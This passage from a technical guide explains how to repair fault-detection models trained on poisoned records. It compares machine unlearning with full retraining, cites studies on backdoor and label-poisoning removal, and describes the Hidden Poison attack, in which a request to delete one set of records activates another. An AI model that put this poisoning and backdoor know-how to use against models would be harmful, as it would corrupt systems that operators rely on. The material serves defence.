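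Crews should inspect all sister machines, meaning those with the same gearbox and any others whose detectors trained on the false labels. They should start with the machines that the frozen model or the vibration alarm ranks highest. The annual sample of 17 in 40 isn't enough because it could leave up to four worn gearboxes undetected.

### Removing records without full retraining

Machine unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Its main advantage over retraining is that it takes less computing, but this saving hardly matters for many fault detectors. Liu and colleagues, for example, processed all 95 CARE cases, including their comparisons, in under 16 minutes on one computer without a graphics processor. Unlearning is more relevant to a large model bought from a supplier, or to one whose training data no longer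 exists.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image and language models. They gave each method every poisoned record and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training, but none consistently matched full retraining. The simplest method continues training on the clean records. It raised accuracy on the most heavily poisoned photographs from 70% to 87%, close to the 89% from retraining, but it typically failed against poison aimed at particular images. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could therefore think the model had recovered when it was still missing the same fault. The researchers suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary data does, and in directions that training on clean data doesn't reverse.

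Investigators also rarely find every bad record. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of an image dataset and found that even full retraining could fail after they had removed 80% of the manipulated images. For example, if someone has put 30 similar fault records into the nearest-neighbour detector's baseline and investigators find 24, the remaining six are still more than the five needed to hide the fault. One unlearning method removed a backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the bad images, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely on swapped labels. In *MUBox* (2025), the success of unlearning also varied greatly with the type of poisoning.

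*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to repair a model when its training data is gone. The model is first trained briefly on a small set of newly made examples with the same kind of error, which makes the error worse. The researchers measure how this changes the model's internal numbers, then move those numbers in the opposite direction. The operator of a bought-in gearbox detector would have to guess correctly what kind of error the supplier's data contained.

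Removing records can cause harm. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which the attacker adds two sets of records whose effects cancel each other out, then asks the operator to delete one set, which activates the other. After records are removed, a model should therefore go through the whole release test again, including the fault types that nobody suspected were affected.
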